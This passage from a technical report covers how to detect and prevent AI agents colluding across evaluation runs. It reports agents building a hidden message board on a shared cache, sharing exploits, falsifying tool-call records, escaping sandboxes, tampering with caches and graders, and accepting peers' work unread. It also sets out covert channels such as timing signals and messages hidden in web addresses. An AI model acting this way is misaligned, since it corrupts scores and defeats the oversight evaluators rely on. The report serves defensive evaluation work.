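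A ring can also trick honest users into adding edges to its targets, which raises the targets' degree and lowers their weight. Among agents, this could happen by accident if other runs open the group's files without using the contents.

Incomplete logs may be a bigger problem than deliberate evasion. If many runs log in with the same credentials, as they did on OpenAI's server, and the log records only the credentials, the graph will merge those runs into one node. Connections can also be lost when two log files name the same page differently. Murtuza initially matched none of the 5,217 deletions on the wiki to a page with edits, because one file included a prefix in page names and the other didn't. After he fixed this, 3,969 matched. Another type of event had no page, author or edit number, so he couldn't place it in the graph. Before concluding that a group doesn't exist, an evaluator could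 plant a few test messages between runs and check that they appear as edges.

### Contact without a shared purpose

Even a correct graph doesn't show why runs were in contact. In 13 of the 22 groups that Facebook investigated, the likes came from malicious browser extensions, so the account owners may not have known they were part of a ring. The graph also can't distinguish runs that cheated from runs that ignored what they read, or from whistleblowers like those in the DeepMind study.

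Edges linking runs to exploit categories help separate these cases. If 20 runs share a folder and 18 of them then pass using the same rare exploit, the folder is a plausible source of the exploit. If none cheats, they may have shared only harmless notes, or the exploit may have failed. A run with no exploit edge may still have helped the others, as some did in July 2026.

Tests of a detector should therefore include honest groups that communicate. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) does this for monitors of small groups of agents that make a joint decision. Its comparison cases include agents that coordinate honestly in a private channel and agents that are told to collude but refuse. A graph detector that flags both kinds may still help find unsanctioned channels, but someone has to read the messages before concluding that the agents in a group cheated.

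## Reading transcripts and infrastructure logs for contact between runs

One person can read everything that 20 runs left in a shared folder in an afternoon. The July 2026 message board had about 1.2 million entries, and the transcripts of the agents that used it often ran to millions of tokens each. Wijk and colleagues worked out who wrote what, who read it and roughly when, largely by having AI models do the reading. Other evaluators could follow the same steps:

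1. Find the place the runs shared and copy everything in it.
2. Work out which run is behind each name in the messages.
3. Match each message to the runs that read it.
4. Estimate when each run first saw another run's message.
5. Pick messages at random and check whether the collection includes their authors' transcripts.

### Finding the shared place and its users

The board occupied one area of the Artifactory server's cache. OpenAI copied this area on 20 July, when it held about 20 million files and folders. Roughly 1.2 million had names starting with "zz". The agents probably chose this prefix because their usual tool listed the cache in reverse alphabetical order, which put the messages at the top. Most of these entries were fragments of files that agents had split up to post. After grouping the fragments, the investigators had about 6,000 files and 63,000 ordinary messages.

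Filtering by prefix misses any agent that ignores the convention, so the investigators also checked a sample of the other 18.8 million entries. They found no deliberate communication in the sample, but more than 90% of its entries related to cheating on hacking tests, and fewer than 5% looked like normal use of the cache. Reading a handful of random entries would have shown that something was wrong, even to someone who didn't know about the prefix.

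The agents also used other channels. The investigators searched for these and found several, but missed one that turned up in a separate search for agents trying to delete messages. OpenAI estimates that the copied area held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication on Artifactory in that period. Agents also passed files to one another through an outside service and through Hugging Face datasets, which a copy of one server would not include.

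The choice of transcripts greatly affected how much of the activity the investigators could see. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. When the investigators traced a random sample of messages to their authors, most of the authors were missing from this set. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered about 30% of the attack-related activity. It then searched for every transcript that mentioned both the board's location and the prefix, which produced 1,196 transcripts, or about 1,300 with the earlier ones. Searching for the shared location finds agents that only read messages or helped, in addition to the most visibly misbehaving agents that a search for misconduct finds.

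### Matching writers to readers

The agents made up their own names. The investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a project until their third visit, when they learned it was an agent. With nearly complete transcripts, they could trace almost any message to its author, and they found that a name usually belonged to the same agent throughout.

The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to find which agents had read other agents' messages. For each section of a transcript, the model listed the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important the agent had read. A message counted as read only if the agent did something with it. The investigators then matched the two lists using names and other distinctive strings. This gave a count of about 110,000 messages, which is too high, probably because the lists included messages that agents had tried and failed to post.

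Evidence that one agent read another's files can help distinguish copying from independent invention. On 9 July, one agent created a folder as a personal mailbox. A second agent did the same about five hours later, but the investigators believe it came up with the idea independently. Other mailboxes followed. The first clear case of copying came later, when an agent opened a mailbox seven minutes after another agent had created it, reasoned that it would use "this new convention", and made its own.

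### Dating the first exposure

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators looked for moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example by running a command that prints the date. They then estimated the times of the actions between two such moments by spacing them evenly over the interval.

The investigators tested this by hiding known times and estimating each one from neighbouring times. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But these tests mostly covered stretches with many known times, and the worst estimate was off by about nine hours. One agent appeared to have falsified its records before the board existed, which the investigators attributed to a wrong time, a wrongly ordered transcript or a false detection.

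An evaluator can avoid some of these errors by checking the order of events within one transcript, which requires no clock. If an agent used an exploit before it first opened the board, it did not learn the exploit there. The evaluator needs clock times to compare runs, for example to determine which of two agents had an exploit first when both posted it a few minutes apart.

### Testing how complete the records are

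For the final check, the investigators picked 100 messages at random, leaving out file fragments, and had an AI agent search every transcript for the action that wrote each one. It found the action for 93 messages. For six more, it identified the likely author but not the action, mostly because the transcript had been cut off or part of it was lost when the agent's computer was reset. It found no author for the remaining message.

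Finding 99 of 100 authors gives 95% confidence that the collection includes the agents that wrote at least 95% of such messages. Its record of what those agents did is less complete, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that it captures a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

Gaps in the record matter more when the evaluator needs both sides of an exchange. If the record includes each side 93% of the time and the losses are independent, it will include both sides of 86% of exchanges. The first set of transcripts held about 30% of the relevant activity, so the same calculation gives about 9%.

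The sample also misses runs that only read the board, such as one that copied an exploit but never posted, because they left no message to trace. To check for such runs, the evaluator needs the server's record of which runs opened or listed the files.

### Monitors that read one run at a time

A monitor, an AI model that reads an agent's reasoning and actions during the run, could alert staff before anyone has to reconstruct a message board. OpenAI says its monitoring of reasoning used to focus on employees' use of coding agents rather than on research runs. The company now aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. It also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people on call cannot show within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

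OpenAI says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that judgement in hindsight. The company describes no test of the monitor that supports this claim, and does not report how often the monitor would page staff about harmless runs. If the monitor wrongly flagged one run in 1,000, an evaluation with 50,000 runs would produce 50 false alarms.

An alert sent a day before the breach might also have come too late to protect the scores. The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face early on 11 July, so "more than a day before" could mean early on 10 July, about 29 hours after the main board started. The agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for every task long before then.

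The July agents were easy to monitor because they wrote openly about what they were doing. They expected a grader to read their actions but seemed unconcerned that it might read their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but suggest it may be partly because OpenAI avoids training on models' reasoning.

Other models' reasoning gives a monitor less evidence of cheating. When the small models trained by Hu and colleagues did not acknowledge a cheat in their reasoning, they mostly left it out rather than presenting it as legitimate, although the training did not reward concealment. In a related experiment, one of these models could still identify the exploits as cheating when asked, but described its own use of them as a way to prevent cheating. Hu and colleagues also cite two studies in which penalising models for disclosing a cheat led them to obscure it. A monitor should therefore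 read commands and submitted files as well as reasoning. Using the monitor's alerts as a training penalty may make the monitor less useful.

A monitor's reports also depend on its categories. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that reviewed conversations with agents handling customers' transactions. The judge had no category for 15 of the 30 failure patterns that people had confirmed, including every failure to track an order's state. It recorded some of these failures under other categories. Of the 74 entries in its record, 43 were under "brand voice". A monitor built to catch reward hacking could similarly log a note from another run as an odd file, and nobody would learn that the two runs had been in contact. The monitor needs a separate category for signs of other runs, such as a file the agent did not create or a sudden "we" in the agent's reasoning.

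### Analysis across many runs

Even with the right categories, a monitor that sees only one transcript cannot detect that 40 other runs opened the same file. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of diagnosing agents' failures by reading a few transcripts, because some patterns appear only across a whole collection.

The Meerkat study found cheating in 3.4% of passing Cybench transcripts, using a method designed for whole collections of transcripts. The method groups similar transcripts, then has an AI agent search the groups for violations described in plain language. If the agent finds a possible violation in one transcript, it can look for the same thing in similar ones. The 3.4% figure counts cheating by individual runs, so it doesn't show how well the method finds contact between runs.

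Wijk and colleagues combined the two approaches. They searched every section of every transcript twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as helping other agents or trying to alert a human. The model rated each passage it found from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then read the highest-rated passages and some random ones, followed leads into the full transcripts and wrote up what they found.

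This used about $400,000 of model time, provided free by OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. Reading 20,000 transcripts equally closely would cost about $6 million. Few evaluators could afford that for a routine check, so it makes sense to start with cheaper methods, such as a text search for a shared path or the graph methods described earlier, and closely read only the runs they flag. The text search worked well in July because everyone already knew where the board was.

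### When the reviewers are unreliable

The AI agents that did this reading made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a figure. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, often without highlighting the most important findings, so the investigators had to take much of it on trust. They think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but no human could have read as much as the agents did in six days.

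The reviewers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One July agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and described it in harmless-sounding terms. The reviewer's write-up did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. When the investigators had a second reviewer look at the case, it suggested that the first had been too harsh, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

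The reviewers were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch a reviewer lying but are not confident that they would have noticed. An evaluator could use a reviewer model from another developer. To estimate the reviewer's error rates, the evaluator could also mix in transcripts from runs known to have been in contact and from runs known to have been isolated. Neither precaution appears in the July investigation.

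### Agents that approve each other's work unread

Having reviewers check one another may not help if they work together for long. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied a ten-round game in which two agents each complete a task and then judge the other's work, with full memory of earlier rounds. An agent may accept the other's work only after receiving its complete log. In the main version, the logs typically run to at least 3,000 characters and each agent can send only about 1,000, so the rule requires both agents to reject.

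The game nevertheless awards 10 points for a verdict that matches the work's actual quality. The work is correct about 87% of the time, so an agent without the log can expect 8.7 points from accepting it and 1.3 from following the rule and rejecting it.

In the first round, neither agent accepted without the log. But over ten rounds, two untrained copies of Qwen3.6-27B both did so in 65.0% of rounds, and every pair came to do so regularly. The agents usually justified it to themselves first. In data from an earlier study of the same game, 98 of 100 agents wrote a private note loosening the rule before they first broke it. A monitor reading these notes would often have had some warning.

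Punishing agents for accepting bad work is not a simple solution. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 1, and accepting bad work costs an extra λ. If p is the chance that the work is correct, rejecting without the log pays better only if

λ > (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

For p = 0.87 the penalty has to exceed 11 points, and it grows without limit as agents get better at their tasks.

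Luo and colleagues instead trained the model on whether it had the evidence:

| What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Judges the work correctly after receiving the whole log | +1 |
| Judges the work wrongly after receiving the whole log | −1 |
| Rejects the work without the whole log | 0 |
| Accepts the work without the whole log | −1 |

They also rewarded each agent for solving its own task, because a version without this reward got worse at the tasks. After training on 192 six-round games, both agents accepted without the log in 1.0% of rounds. Task success was 86.5%, compared with 87.0% before, although the loss could be as large as five points given the uncertainty. When a trained agent worked with an untrained one, the trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts and the untrained agent in 69.0%.

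These are large effects, but they come from ten test sequences in one environment, always with two agents. The remedy also requires retraining the model, which most evaluators cannot do. They could more easily adopt the test for missing evidence. Luo and colleagues ran it without an AI judge, by cutting each log into 50-character pieces and counting the log as received if at least 99% of the pieces appeared word for word in the messages. An evaluator could similarly check whether a reviewer that cleared a run had ever opened that run's transcript.

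### Records that agents cannot change

All of this depends on the records being genuine. Wijk and colleagues found falsified records of tool calls in at least 96 of their transcripts (about 7%), where the transcript did not match what the agent's computer had done. The cases they found were small tests and easy to spot, but their search missed some, including one by the agent that had started the board. More thorough falsification would be harder to find.

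OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. It may have meant attempts to edit log files on the agents' own computers, which failed because a different mechanism recorded the transcripts. But false results still entered the transcripts, so a monitor that relied on such transcripts would have read those false results.

The board's contents are probably genuine. Agents tried to delete or edit messages, and the investigators saw none succeed. But by 19 July agents had administrator rights over the system that ran the server, so they may have been able to change messages before OpenAI made its copy a day later. Resets also accidentally erased records of an estimated 3–4% of the agents' activity after they had found the board, and one agent later wondered about messages it could not remember sending.

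Luo and colleagues suggest signed tool outputs and append-only logs as technical safeguards. A signature shows whether an output has been changed since it was signed, but if the agent controls the computer that produces the output, a false result can carry a valid signature. An append-only log accepts new entries and never changes old ones. This helps only if the agents cannot take over the machine that stores the log. In July, some agents gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox, so a log kept there would not have been safe.

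To reconstruct contact between runs, an evaluator needs the following records, written as events happen to a system that the agents cannot reach:

| Record | What it is needed for |
|---|---|
| Commands and network traffic, observed from outside the agent's virtual machine | Checking the transcript against what actually ran |
| Every write, read and folder listing on shared services, with a separate identity for each run | Matching writers to readers, including runs that never post |
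| The time of each action, from one clock | Establishing which run had an exploit first |
| Regular copies of shared storage | Recovering messages that agents or staff later delete |
| Reasoning and outputs, saved by the servers that run the model | Keeping what a reset would erase |
| Each submission and the grader's result | Finding out whether a shared exploit changed a score |

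## Telling shared exploits from independent discovery by identical models

If the records are complete, an evaluator can check whether one run read what another wrote. Otherwise, the main evidence is often that the two runs behaved alike. But copies of the same model behave alike even without communicating, which is the biggest obstacle to applying the statistics used to detect exam cheating to agents.

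### How often copies of one model make the same mistake

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, had eight open models answer 1,171 problems eight times each. Suppose n of a model's answers to one problem are wrong, and n_a of those give the particular wrong answer a. The chance that two of the wrong answers coincide is

Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

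If six answers are wrong, four of them "12" and two of them "15", then 14 of the 30 ordered pairs of wrong answers match, or 47%. The table shows the averages for Qwen3, which can answer with or without reasoning first. Each range covers two sizes of the model.

| Benchmark | Answer format | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | open | 49–51% | 30–38% |
| AIME | open | 19–26% | 10–14% |
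| AMC | open | 25–59% | 16–22% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4 options | 74–77% | 61–65% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 options | 75–77% | 59–60% |

If two wrong answers were random guesses, they would coincide 33% of the time with four options and 11% with ten. Reasoning raised the rate at which wrong answers coincided in all ten comparisons. Agents usually reason before they act, so the figures with reasoning are probably the better guide, although some of these averages are based on few problems.

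Independent searches also converge on the same exploits. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), researchers repeatedly trained a standard learning algorithm to score goals in an ice hockey video game. Its 20 solutions were all versions of two shots, 11 of one and 9 of the other, even though a method that rewarded variety found eight more ways to score. By Althoubi's formula, two of the 20 solutions picked at random would use the same shot 48% of the time.

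*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models as coding agents on 50 bug reports, running each model five times per report, each time in a fresh container. On 19 of the tasks, GPT-5 submitted a failing patch in all five runs. Two of its failed patches for the same task shared 36% of their distinct code tokens, compared with 5% for patches from different tasks. Some of this overlap is unavoidable because the patches try to fix the same bug, but an investigator searching for shared text could easily have mistaken these isolated runs for copying.

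Asking the same question with new material doesn't remove such habits. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of mortgage processing, has two sets of documents for each question. A model that got the first version wrong was 3.0 to 10.7 times as likely to get the second wrong as one that got the first right.

### How much different models have in common

Comparing runs of different models helps less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. On the larger of the two leaderboards in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was somewhat higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. A Google model and a Writer model with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got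 wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, among 15 models, those that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Gorbett and colleagues found that two models made the same error in 9.8% of cases if they belonged to the same family and 8.9% if they didn't, but the rate was higher for models from different families under a second way of reading the models' judgments.

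*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. A null model based on people would therefore set the expected correlation between independent AI agents far too low.

In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran 17 models separately on research tasks. The task explained much more of the variation in cheating than the model did, and on one task, every model that ran it used the same exploit.

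### Fifteen matches in thirty, recalculated

The earlier example with 30 impossible tasks assumed that two isolated runs would use the same exploit on a task 20% of the time. Most of the figures above concern wrong answers, not exploits, but they make 40% at least as plausible. The table shows how using 40% changes the result for a pair with 15 matches.

| | Match probability 0.2 | Match probability 0.4 |
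|---|---|---|
| Expected matches | 6 | 12 |
| ω for 15 matches | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| Chance of 15 or more | 0.00023 | 0.18 |
| Innocent pairs with 15 or more, out of 499,500 | 115 | 88,000 |
| Matches needed after Bonferroni correction | 20 | 27 |
| Copying pairs caught at that threshold | 29% | 1% |

At 0.4, more than one innocent pair in six has 15 or more matches, so that many matches is no longer evidence of copying. Raising the threshold to compensate makes the test almost useless against a run that copies half the time. About 120 tasks would bring the power back above 90%, if a run's choices on different tasks are independent.

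### Measuring the null model with isolated runs

The evaluator therefore has to measure how often isolated runs match on each task. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) show how important this measurement is. They studied questions on which repeated samples from one model settled on a wrong answer, and calculated how much of the agreement different null models would produce.

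For GPT-4.1, a null model that spread wrong answers evenly over the options reproduced only 34–55% of the agreement between samples. When Zhang and colleagues used other batches of samples to estimate the most common wrong answers to each question, the figure rose to 59–93%. For five open models, it was nearly 100%. An evaluator who assumed an even spread would have seen signs of contact between samples that were independent.

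Allowing GPT-4.1's preferences to vary between batches more than explained the remaining agreement. Nobody had recorded the sampling settings, which may have differed between batches. To avoid this problem, the evaluator should run the baseline at the same time as the suspect runs, with the same software and settings.

With a small baseline, the wrong formula can also overestimate the match probability. If the true probability is 0.2 and eight isolated runs pass the task, summing the squares of the observed shares gives 0.3 on average, because this counts each run as matching itself. Althoubi's formula avoids this error. With 20 isolated passes per task, the standard error is about 0.045 for one task and 0.008 for the average over 30 tasks. If only a fifth of isolated runs pass, the evaluator needs about 100 runs per task to get 20 passes.

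The evaluator can also count matches between pairs of isolated runs directly. This accounts for correlations between choices within a run, which are likely. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten word-guessing games in a row with memory of earlier games, and having cheated once made them much more likely to cheat again. But 200 isolated runs form only 19,900 pairs, which is enough to show that 15 matches are common but too few to show that 27 matches have a probability of one in ten million.

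### Comparing runs inside and outside a group

If runs shared infrastructure in groups, such as 100 runs per server, the evaluator can compare match rates within servers and between them. The model's habits affect both rates, so a higher rate within servers suggests contact between runs. The evaluator can check whether chance explains the difference by shuffling the server labels among runs that had the same task and started at the same time, then counting how often the shuffled labels give a difference at least as large.

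As with cheating rates, the comparison must be made within each task. In July 2026, some agents with identical tasks formed teams on the message board, and they would have behaved alike even without communicating.

An average can also miss a small group of copying runs. Suppose that 10 of the 100 runs on a server copy from one another, and that pairs within this group match on 70% of tasks while all other pairs match on 40%. The group accounts for only 45 of the server's 4,950 pairs, so it raises the average by about 0.3 percentage points. The evaluator should also compare the number of pairs with very high match counts.

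In a similar comparison of Colombian exam rooms, Romero and colleagues found less apparent copying where supervision was stricter and where students worked on different parts of the test at the same time. This could mean that the index detects copying or that the precautions prevent it. But Romero and colleagues warn that the rooms were not assigned at random, so the difference could have another cause.

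### Knowledge a run could not have obtained alone

Some details in a transcript are hard to explain unless the agents were in contact. In July 2026, agents addressed one another by invented names, replied to questions and used tools that other agents had written. An agent in a properly isolated run would have had no information about whom to address.

Not every shared detail is this informative. If a name comes from the task's title, another copy with the same task might invent it too. A long, randomly generated string is better evidence than one the model made up. A shared false belief can have a common source. Many July agents wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts, but each could have got this idea from the paper describing the benchmark.

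Two agents can show the same rare skill without having been in contact. On 9 July, one agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, and OpenAI says a second agent independently did the same later that night. Before treating a shared detail as evidence of contact, the evaluator should check whether it appears in the isolated runs, the task files or any website the agents could reach.

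### Opening and closing the channel at random

Suppose connected runs use the same exploit 60% of the time. They might have matched that often without contact, or they might have matched only 40% of the time, with contact adding the other 20 percentage points. The match rate alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

A randomised rerun can help distinguish shared exploits from independent discovery. The evaluator repeats the same tasks and randomly chooses which runs get the suspected channel. Because the choice is random, the model's habits, the budgets, and how difficult or tempting the tasks are will be the same on average with and without the channel. The difference in cheating between the two groups therefore estimates the channel's effect. Vaid used this logic when he varied what agents saw in a shared record, but no published study seems to have rerun a suspect evaluation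 this way, so this is a proposal.

Runs with an open channel influence one another, so the evaluator should randomise whole groups rather than individual runs. Suppose there are 40 groups of 25 runs, each group has its own server, and 20 groups have an open channel. Cheating averages 60% in the open groups and 40% in the closed ones, with a standard deviation of 15 points between groups of the same kind. The standard error of the difference is 15 × √(2/20), or 4.7 points, so the 20-point difference is more than four standard errors. Treating the 1,000 runs as independent would shrink the standard error to 3.1 points and overstate the certainty. With only five groups of each kind, there would be a 1 in 252 chance of every open group cheating more than every closed group even if the channel had no effect.

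The closed groups still need the channel's legitimate functions. If the channel is a package cache, each run should get a private copy, because missing software could drive agents to cheat. The evaluator should also start new runs for each condition, since agents that have seen a cheat may still cheat in the next task.

In one of Vaid's experiments, 48 of 84 agents copied cheats that other agents had written, but only 11 of 84 copied cheats written by the experimenters. A rerun that puts an artificial message in the channel could therefore miss much of the effect.

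The result is an average for the rerun and doesn't identify which of the original runs were in contact. The effect may also vary a lot between groups, because a channel makes little difference until an agent finds an exploit to share. The evaluator should report each group's result as well as the average.

### When the baseline is contaminated

An isolated baseline hides contact between agents if some of its runs were not really isolated. Suppose half of them had read and followed a note recommending one exploit for each of the 30 tasks, and that isolated runs would choose the recommended exploit 10% of the time. With the exploit shares from the earlier example, the estimated match probability rises from 0.2 to 0.35. The apparent chance of 15 or more matches then rises from 0.023% to 6.5%, so a pair that had copied and matched on 15 tasks would not look unusual.

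*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a measure that needs no separate baseline. It compares how often two models share a wrong answer with how often the remaining models do so on the same question. An evaluator could compare runs this way, but the comparison would fail if many of the remaining runs had read the same message board.

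Isolating a model during a test also can't remove what it learned in training. OpenAI's research model had learned in training to improvise ways of communicating. An isolated copy of such a model might search for a shared folder and leave notes in it, even with no other agent there to read them. A note is therefore weak evidence of contact, but a reply to its particular contents is strong evidence.

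Also, when agents already cheat often in isolation, contact between them can raise the cheating rate only slightly. If isolated runs cheat 95% of the time, a shared exploit can add at most five percentage points.

The right baseline depends on the question. To learn whether runs exchanged information during this test, the correct comparison is with isolated runs of the current model. To learn where the behavior came from, the evaluator needs a version saved before the model had access to the channel. That version may also be less capable, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Models derived from the affected one can't replace the earlier version because they may have inherited the behavior.

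### From a flag to a finding

Even with a good baseline, a flag can easily be wrong. If a share π of pairs were in contact, the test has power s and its false positive rate is f, then

share of flags that are right = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Suppose 1 pair in 1,000 was in contact, and a test has 80% power and a 0.1% false positive rate. Among 499,500 pairs, about 500 were in contact, and the test flags 400 of them along with 499 pairs that were not. Only about 44% of the flags are correct. If the evaluator has underestimated the models' natural similarity and the false positive rate is really 1%, that share falls to 7%.

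Other evidence can raise the share of correct flags again. If logs narrow the search to pairs that opened the same unusual folder, and 1 in 10 of those pairs were in contact, about 99% of the flags are correct. A second similarity index would help much less, because it would depend on the same null model.

Exam authorities don't treat a flag as proof. Romero and colleagues write that copying indices are "merely intended to raise flags". Colombian authorities look for rooms with many flags and make every student in them retake the test under stricter supervision, much as the Chicago schools retested suspicious classrooms.

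Retests are more informative for agents than for students. A student can retake an exam only a few times and may learn something in between, but an evaluator can start hundreds of copies of the same model with no memory of the first attempt. Suppose the later of two flagged runs matched the earlier one on 15 tasks. The evaluator can rerun the later agent's tasks 200 times in isolation. If 35 of these reruns match the earlier run on at least 15 tasks, the model's habits explain the flag. If none do, the chance of such a match arising independently is probably below 1.5%. That is still not enough to accuse a pair picked from half a million, so the evaluator should look for a record of contact or for knowledge that the later agent could not have obtained alone.

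How certain the evaluator needs to be depends on what they will do about a flag. Wrongly flagging a student may be a serious injustice, whereas wrongly flagging a run usually wastes only the computing time needed to repeat it. If 44% of flags are right, rerunning is worthwhile whenever the harm from leaving a bad score in place is more than about 2.3 times the expense of the rerun. Publicly stating that a model's agents coordinated requires much stronger evidence.

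### What to do with affected scores

Passes from confirmed exploits are easy to discard, but it is harder to score runs that could have reached the channel and passed without any visible exploit. Until someone reruns them, the evaluator can report a range, counting these passes as failures for the lower bound and as successes for the upper bound.

Simply dropping the exposed runs can distort the score. Suppose there are 1,000 runs, half on easy tasks with an 80% pass rate and half on hard tasks with a 10% pass rate, so the true score is 45%. Agents on hard tasks are more likely to look for help, as they were in July 2026. If the evaluator drops 300 exposed runs, all on hard tasks, the remaining 700 have a pass rate of 60%. Averaging the separate pass rates for easy and hard tasks gives 45% again, but only if the exposed runs were otherwise typical for their tasks.

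Rerunning is safer, and it should include every run that could have reached the channel. If the evaluator repeats only the suspicious passes, some honest passes will fail the second time by bad luck, while runs that failed by bad luck the first time won't be repeated. Colombia's rule avoids this problem because everyone in the room retakes the test.

If a rerun is impossible, the margin of error has to allow for contact, but ordinary similarity mustn't count as dependence. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates the correlation ρ in the design effect from A, the chance that two agents give the same answer after communicating:

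ρ = (NA − 1) / (N − 1)

For a single team of N agents, this makes the effective sample size 1/A for any N. If 40 of 100 isolated runs cheated, A would be about 0.52 and the effective sample size about 2, even though the runs are independent and should count as 100. An evaluator should instead estimate ρ from how much more the results vary between groups than they would if the runs were independent.

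Sometimes the evaluator has to withdraw the test. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and removed it from its index of evaluations. It also did not automatically let its lower-risk hacking tests resume.

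## Keeping evaluation runs and graders isolated

If one run can change anything that another run can observe, the two can communicate. In July 2026, each agent had a virtual computer that the others could not enter, but they could all reach the same package server, which was enough for them to communicate. To isolate runs, an evaluator has to find everything they share, then either give each run its own copy or stop the runs from changing it.

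### Shared surfaces

| What runs share | How information passes | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Package cache | Downloads leave files and folder names that others can list | A cache for each run, or one that no run can change |
| Credentials | One login lets every run write to the same place | Separate, short-lived credentials for each run |
| File store | A run leaves files for others to find | Separate storage, deleted after the run |
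| Web access | Agents post messages or put them in web addresses | Saved copies of pages, or a short list of approved sites |
| Error pages | The page shows what other runs requested | The same fixed message for every error |
| Grader output | Accepted submissions become visible to other runs | No results for other runs until all have finished |
| Memory kept between runs | Notes carry an exploit into a later run | An empty memory at the start of each run |
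| Host machine | An agent breaks out of its sandbox and finds other runs | A virtual machine for each run |

Nobody seems to have measured how much each countermeasure helps. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares that year's security incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Raftari predicts, but has not tested, that separate credentials and storage will reduce the spread of techniques between runs.

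An agent can change a package cache just by downloading from it, because the cache fetches and stores any requested package it doesn't already hold. According to Wijk and colleagues, Artifactory doesn't keep its users' activity separate, and agents noticed other runs' downloads before they exchanged any messages. To prevent this, the evaluator can fill a cache before the evaluation and then block all changes. Every run can use this one copy, so 1,000 runs with a 5-gigabyte cache need 5 gigabytes of storage instead of 5,000. A missing file can make a task impossible, and the notes on Artifactory in May 2026 began with one, so the evaluator should do a trial run before filling the cache to find out which packages the tasks require.

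A shared cache also lets one run tamper with another's task. According to OpenAI, on 9 July an agent replaced the trusted cached copy of a test program's environment with its own version. Any machine that then requested the trusted copy could have received and run the agent's code. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did.

Giving each run its own credentials also makes it easier to work out which agent wrote what. But it can't stop an agent from opening an account on a public website and sharing it with other agents. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking test in July 2026 in which one agent left public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. The agent also explained how to reuse the accounts it had left behind, and later agents did so. AISI had put the runs in virtual machines, and no agent tried to break out of one.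 They didn't need to, because AISI had deliberately given them open internet access.

Agents that can't post on websites can still send each other messages through the web, because a request to read a page also carries text. OpenAI gives an invented example of an agent that requests a web address containing its answer to question 12 and a plea for the answer to question 19. If the site lists recent requests on a page, other agents can read the message there. A web cache that fetches live pages on demand has the same weakness, because it passes the address on to the site. Using pages saved before the evaluation starts avoids this problem.

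Even a server that displays nothing can carry information between runs. For example, one run could download a certain package to signal "1" and leave it alone to signal "0". A second run could then request the same package and measure the delay, which is shorter if the cache already holds a copy. At one signal a second, a 300-character note would take about 40 minutes. The July agents didn't need such a slow method, and agents that had never been in contact would first have to arrive at the same code. Raftari nevertheless recommends testing for channels that use timing, file names, caches and shared errors.

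### Keeping the grader out of reach

OpenAI found that some agents tried to put malicious code into the environment where the evaluator's own software ran. Others left scripts that would send a message when the grader started. An evaluator can make both much harder by grading in this order:

1. Shut down the agent's machine, including any programs still running on it.
2. Copy out only the files that the task asked for.
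3. Start a clean machine with a fresh copy of the tests and no network connection.
4. Grade the submission there, send the result to the evaluator alone, and delete the machine.

CAISI notes that SWE-bench Verified usually restores the original tests before scoring. Running the submitted code could still cause the grader to give a wrong score, so strict re-grading remains necessary.

The evaluator can also generate a different answer for each run. For a hacking task, the secret string could be

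flag = HMAC(secret key, task name and run number)

where HMAC is a standard function whose output nobody can predict without the key. The key must stay off every machine that an agent might break into. ExploitGym already used an HMAC, but Wijk and colleagues report that a calculation with the default seed reproduced a real flag, so the July agents could work out the rest.

If each run had its own flag, an answer copied from another run would fail, and the evaluator could tell which run it came from. If run 212 submits run 87's flag, information has passed between them, and the evaluator can show this without a null model.

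Giving each run a separate answer doesn't protect against shared methods, because a run that learns another's exploit can use it to get its own flag. Separate answers also don't work when the answer is a fact about the world, as in the lookup task behind the German wiki, so the evaluator would have to give runs different questions.

### Resets and staggered launches

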